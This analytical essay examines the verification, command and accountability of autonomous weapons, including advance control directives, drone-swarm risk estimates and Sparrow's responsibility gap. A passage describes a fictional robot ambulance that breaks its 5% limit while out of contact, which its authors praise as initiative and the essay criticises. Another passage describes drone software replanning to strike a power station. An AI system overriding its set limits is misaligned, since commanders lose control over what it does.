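Arms control has usually relied on counting things. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can measure a launcher. An inspector can see an attack drone's camera, computer and perhaps its antenna, but not whether its software waits for a pilot to mark a target. A technician could load one version of the software for the inspection and another for the attack. Even inspectors who see the real code may not be able to tell whether a human will choose the targets, because the crew of a weapon such as the Phalanx can change its mode. Governments are also reluctant to show their code to a rival, who could search it for ways to deceive the weapon.

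*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes verifying what happened in an attack instead of what a weapon can do. Armed forces would keep tamper-proof records showing that a person controlled each engagement. To protect their secrets, they would give an international body only a hash of each record, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. If an attack later looked suspicious, the body could ask for the full record and check that its hash matched the one it already held.

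Inspectors would not need to read every record. Suppose a force carried out 10,000 strikes, 100 of them without human approval. If inspectors picked 300 records at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one violation.

This works only if the records are honest and complete. A force could leave the 100 strikes out, or have an officer press a button without looking at the screen. Investigators could find missing strikes by comparing the records with wreckage and craters, but that is slow in peacetime and often impossible in a war. Checking only whether somebody gave approval would not reveal that the officer never looked. Inspectors would learn more from a record of how long the officer spent and what evidence was on the screen.

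Rules could instead cover things that investigators can observe. A treaty might ban autonomous attacks on people, or confine autonomous weapons to areas without civilians, without restricting interceptors. Evidence from the attack site would show whom or what the weapon hit and where, though not always whether a machine had chosen the target. If rules required a radio link, investigators could easily check a recovered drone for one, but finding it would not show that anybody had used it, and jamming would soon make such links useless.

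National rules are easier to enforce than international ones because a legislature can order its own armed forces to keep records, send investigators with security clearances to read them and cut the budget of a programme that hides them. Kelly's bill would create most of what such an investigation needs, since it requires target records, incident reports and classified briefings to Congress twice a year. American legislators could use these to find out whether commanders were still supervising their weapons, without revealing much to an enemy.

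## Can people command forces whose individual decisions they do not make?

Governments can demand tests and records, but an officer who releases weapons that pick their own targets still has to command attacks that nobody will approve individually. Armies have long let subordinates make decisions without approving each one. About 150 years ago, the Prussian army developed an approach in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. Western armies now call this mission command.

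Some writers would extend mission command to machines. People would no longer approve each attack, but would keep command by setting limits beforehand, having some way to stop the operation and answering for the result. This is looser than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that over 70 states supported a binding standard of that kind in March 2026. However, Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that people often find the phrase vague and impractical.

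### Deciding in advance

A person can lose track of a machine in several ways. A program that defends a computer network acts too fast to follow, a swarm does too many things at once, and an uncrewed submarine on a long patrol does so little that its overseer stops paying attention. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders record their decisions in an "advance control directive" before such a mission starts. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to state which treatments they would refuse if they became too ill to speak.

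Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow. Engineers would slow down the network defence and speed up the submarine patrol. For a swarm, they would run many simulated missions quickly and show the commander how much the results varied. Devitt mentions an existing wargame tool that delays messages and corrupts sensor readings, which could show how well a plan works when information is bad.

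She suggests nine headings for the directive:

1. What the machine can do, and its weak points
2. The terrain, weather and other conditions it is fit for
3. The missions it may carry out
4. The laws and policies that apply
5. The commander's goals, values and appetite for risk
6. Who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer
7. Safety procedures
8. What to do with damaged machines
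9. What the machine must record for later review

A signature alone would not make the commander responsible. Devitt argues that people are responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and can act on what they know. An officer whose staff withheld half the facts to get a signature would not meet these conditions. Devitt calls soldiers who take the blame for a system they no longer understand or influence "cooked apples", as opposed to "bad apples", who break the rules deliberately.

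Devitt admits that after more than 40 years, there is plenty of evidence that medical directives do little for the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that an autonomous system can have a narrower set of functions and cannot change its mind about the agreement. These differences help only a little, because medical directives often fail when nobody foresaw the situation, and a machine that follows its instructions exactly will fail for the same reason. A doctor or relative can at least ask what the patient would have wanted.

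A commander's directive can't make an attack legitimate in the way that a patient's consent legitimizes a medical decision about their own body, because the people under the drones have not agreed to it. Devitt points out that commanders risk legal liability and lasting guilt, but those risks do not replace the consent of the people attacked.

### A robot that exceeds its limit

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same title, *Meaningful Human Command*, for the broader idea of treating a machine as a subordinate under mission command. The commander states an intent (the operation's purpose, method and desired end), and the machine works out the details within set limits. They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of an autonomous system and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

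A fictional story about a robot ambulance illustrates the idea. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send a helicopter. The robot offers the commander three routes: a fast one in the open, a slower one partly under trees, and a well-hidden one over steep ground. The commander chooses the second and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the robot must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

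On the way, the robot slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2% to 3%, so it only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour would add 7%. The robot sends a message that doesn't get through. The robot takes the detour anyway, on the grounds that the commander wanted above all to save the soldier's life. The commander hears about it partway through and approves it. The soldier reaches the surgeons.

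Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as disciplined initiative, the quality that mission command asks of a good subordinate. For an ambulance, they are probably right. But the robot set aside its 5% limit when nobody could enforce it, and a weapon that relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact would be much more dangerous. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that a summary issued in April 2026 by the chair of the UN expert talks calls on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters. The commander in the story also erred by not telling the robot what to do if nobody answered. The right default may be to keep going for an ambulance, but a weapon should hold fire.

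Robert Bunker, the analyst from whom Adams took the term "human space", assessed in 2020 which principles of mission command could apply to machines. He answered no for mutual trust, yes for risk-taking, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four mixed answers to yes, with qualifications. They support this mainly with the ambulance story, in which an imaginary robot works as its designers hoped. The story illustrates their claim but doesn't show that a real machine could do the same.

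### How far is a drone like a lieutenant?

Much of the way a captain commands a platoon carries over to drones, but three parts of the relationship do not.

Orders between people rely on a shared understanding that nobody has to write down. A lieutenant ordered to destroy radar trucks who finds one parked beside a hospital will probably realise that the captain didn't have this case in mind. Software will hold fire only if someone anticipated hospitals or trained it on similar cases. Soldiers may also believe a machine shares an understanding that it lacks. Hepworth and colleagues describe a supply robot that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has grown attached to the sergeant, when in fact a quirk in its programming makes it prioritise a familiar signal.

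Soldiers can also refuse. The Cove reminds Australian officers facing a doubtful AI recommendation that they "can say no", and soldiers have a duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order. Some refusals could be built into weapons. Australian researchers have proposed "minimally-just autonomy", in which weapons learn to avoid protected objects and people who signal surrender. This could prevent some crimes that frightened or vengeful soldiers commit. But a commander who wanted a massacre might need only one technician to remove the safeguard from every drone, instead of having to persuade every soldier in a platoon.

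The law on punishment also assumes human subordinates. If soldiers murder prisoners, a court can try them and any commander who knew or should have known about the crime and did nothing. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains why this law fits machines badly. A machine cannot form a criminal intent. A fast weapon may also give its commander no warning before the harm occurs. And because commanders authorise the attack earlier, they can deny knowing what the weapon went on to do. The state remains responsible under international law for what its armed forces authorise, but it can keep the evidence from its own citizens.

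### Fifty drones for thirty minutes

Suppose a commander releases 50 one-way attack drones over an area 10 kilometres by 10, to destroy air-defence radars. The drones search by themselves and disable themselves after 30 minutes. The commander has decided:

- the purpose, which is to open a path for aircraft
- the kind of target, and how close a match the software needs before attacking
- the place, the start time and the time limit
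- the number of drones, and so the largest possible number of attacks
- how many drones may attack the same object
- what a drone must do if it loses contact or is unsure
- that the risk to civilians is acceptable

The software decides which radars to attack, in what order and with which drones.

The commander can estimate that risk. Suppose the area contains 20 harmless objects that resemble an air-defence radar, such as weather radars and lorries with dishes, and the software has a 1% chance of attacking each. The chance of at least one wrong attack is then 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). These figures are invented, but a commander could ask for real ones and decide whether opening the path is worth the risk. The estimate leaves out that all 50 drones run the same program and so share its faults, which is why the limit on drones per object matters.

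The next table widens the commander's order one step at a time, keeping each earlier change.

| What the commander authorises | Foresee the result? | Stop it? | Refuse it? | Answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radars only, 10 × 10 km, 30 minutes | Mostly | By radio, or when the time runs out | Yes, by not launching | Yes |
| The same for 24 hours | Less well, because people and troops move | Only by radio for most of the day | Yes, but only for the whole day at once | Yes |
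| Also an area of 40 × 40 km | Only as an average | The same | Yes, but knowing less about what is there | Yes, for the risk taken |
| Also any military vehicle | Poorly | The same, though mistakes are harder to notice | Yes, but not for any particular kind of vehicle | Yes, if someone has measured the risk |
| Also freedom to change the plan | No | Only on learning of the change in time | Not the new plan | Mainly for having granted that freedom |

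Even under the original order, a lorry at 60 km/h could cross the whole area in ten minutes, so the commander's information about who is there starts to go out of date immediately. Over 24 hours, families may return to a village, friendly troops may advance into the area, or the two governments may sign a ceasefire. The half-hour limit would stop the drones even if jamming cut every link, but with a 24-hour limit, drones that had landed to save power could attack long after a ceasefire.

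The larger area is 16 times the size of the original. If it is similar countryside, it contains 320 objects that resemble radars, and the chance of at least one wrong attack rises to 96%. The commander should expect about three wrong attacks, but no longer knows the area well enough to say where they are likely to happen.

Allowing attacks on any military vehicle has an even larger effect, because far more civilian objects look like a lorry than like a radar. If 5,000 civilian vehicles are in the area and the software still has a 1% chance of mistaking each one, it could mistake 50 of them, as many as there are drones. To return to the original order's level of risk, the software would have to mistake only one vehicle in 25,000.

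Some freedom to replan is harmless. If an enemy shoots down ten drones, the other 40 can divide the targets among themselves without changing anything the commander cared about. But the software might calculate that the quickest way to silence the radars is to hit the power station that supplies them, which may also supply a hospital. If the order stated only an intent, to keep the air defences quiet for a day, the strike would arguably comply with it. To refuse the new plan, the commander would have to learn of it before the drones carried it out.

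*Losing the Loop*, a paper from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, makes a similar distinction. One level of its scale covers systems that select and act independently within defined missions. The next covers adaptive, self-directed systems, and the risks listed for it include loss of command clarity. The original 50 drones belong to the first of these levels, but by the last row of the table they belong to the second, although they may be the same aircraft.

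### Who would answer for a wrong strike?

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that sufficiently autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame. In his example, an aircraft run by AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow considers three candidates for a war crimes trial.

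The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will make choices the programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an artillery officer accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine would not work either, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and nobody would seriously believe that a robot suffers when its gears go unoiled.

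Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be fully responsible. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Using these weapons would therefore be unfair either to the victims or to an officer who was blamed for something they could not control.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers the most useful reply. He accepts that responsibility requires control but asks what the commander controls. By his definition, a person controls an outcome if it would happen whenever the person gave a certain order and not otherwise. The commander of the 50 drones controls whether anyone in the area faces the risk of an attack, but not whether the drones hit a particular weather radar, because in a slightly different situation they might fly past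 it.

He compares this to a mountain rescue in which the leader knowingly sends rangers into danger to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Whether the leader also deserves blame depends on the evidence available and how carefully they weighed it.

This works well for the original drone order, because the commander can say, "I accepted an 18% chance of a wrong strike, and this is why," but it works less well when nobody can state the risk. Himmelreich tries to answer only the objection about control, and he notes that responsibility usually also requires knowledge. But an officer who launches a weapon without knowing how dangerous it is may be reckless, which is itself a reason for blame.

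In some remaining cases, everyone was careful but the machine still bombed people who were surrendering. Victims' relatives might get an explanation and an apology but no culprit. Sparrow accepts that this sometimes happens in war but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, so part of the dispute is about how often it would happen. It need not be typical for drones that hunt radars within tight limits, but it could be in the last row of the table.

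Other critics think Sparrow looks for a single culprit when many people share the decision. Schulzke points out in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility between levels. The philosopher Michael Robillard writes in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us". These are good reasons not to let officers blame the machine. But when designers, testers, commanders and operators all share responsibility, each can blame the others, and INSS warns that the more autonomous a system is, the less clear it becomes who caused what. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further, offering a formal proof that accountability is impossible in groups of people and AI agents under specified conditions, though the proof applies only to units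 that meet them.

Devitt's sixth heading would at least establish, before a mission, who is responsible for each part of it. If the software attacked something outside its authorised categories, the manufacturer and the testers would have to answer first. If it attacked a permitted kind of target in a crowded place, the commander who chose the place would have to answer.

### Weapons that go on learning

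The commander's whole estimate depends on a measured error rate. Most AI systems learn only from fixed data before anyone uses them, but others keep learning in use. Homeland Security Newswire points out that a certificate describes a system under certain conditions at a certain time, so it becomes less meaningful as the system changes. An enemy could also deliberately mislead a system that is still learning. If a weapon started treating civilian vans as military after seeing enough soldiers in vans, the tested error rate would no longer apply.

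Testing a weapon takes many trials even when its software stays the same. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below *p*, testers need about 3/*p* trials without a mistake. That is about 300 trials for an error rate of 1%, but 75,000 for one mistake in 25,000 vehicles. If the weapon then learns something new, the testers may have to start again.

An army can avoid much of this problem by not letting weapons learn during a mission. *Autonomous Weapon Systems – An Alleged Responsibility Gap* (2017) argues against Sparrow that programmers control when and how a weapon learns, so they can be responsible for the results. The drones could record sensor data, and engineers could retrain the software at a base and test it before anyone used it again. The Cove raises the possibility of a new legal review whenever the model behind a decision-support system is updated, retrained or replaced, and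 the same rule would make sense for weapons.

A weapon with frozen software falls behind an enemy who changes camouflage every week, and an army under pressure will be tempted to shorten the tests. The army could reduce this problem by letting the software learn how to fly through new kinds of jamming while freezing the part that determines what counts as a target, although in some systems the two may be hard to separate.

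Battlefield conditions can also change after the software is frozen. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck, when the enemy has only put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Narrow limits on where and when drones operate are therefore useful even after thorough testing, because they keep the drones in conditions closer to those of the tests.

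### Officers who stop deciding

Setting good limits takes judgement, which officers may not develop if machines make the smaller decisions. Another article on The Cove argues that when staff use AI to frame problems and generate options, their work shifts from thinking to supervising outputs. It warns of "intellectual atrophy" rather than a sudden disaster.

Like Goldfarb and Lindsay, the Australian general Ryan thinks AI will make human expertise more valuable. His reason is that people handle purpose, leadership and empathy better than machines do. But that expertise can also become rarer if fewer officers get to practise it.

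Devitt's method would provide some practice. An officer preparing a directive might work through hundreds of simulated attacks, more than most officers see in a career. But she expects these "autonomy commanders" to need patience with detail and skill with probabilities, and to have less need than traditional commanders for the self-control and endurance that battle demands. That seems too optimistic if the same person must also decide, in a few confused minutes, whether to call the drones back. Devitt leaves open whether one officer would do both jobs. If two officers split them, the one watching the battle might not know why the other chose a particular limit, or when it was safe to change it.

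There is little direct evidence of skill loss among commanders. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the effect of the US Army's generative AI tools on human thinking and decisions is unexplored. A possible example of skill loss comes from aviation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not understand what the aircraft was doing and let it stall, and all 228 people aboard died. Devitt cites the crash as an example of what can happen when people misunderstand a machine. The crash is consistent with skill loss, but the pilots also had confusing instruments and very little time, so we can't tell from it how much lack of practice contributed.

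The US Navy's recovery in air combat after it set up TOPGUN suggests that realistic training can restore a neglected skill, at least while people who still have it are available to teach it. To check whether officers are losing the skills of command, armies could test them once a year on planning an attack and setting its limits without software, then compare the scores of those who use AI every day with those of officers who don't. If the daily users got steadily worse, armies could give them more practice before they had to command without the software in a war.
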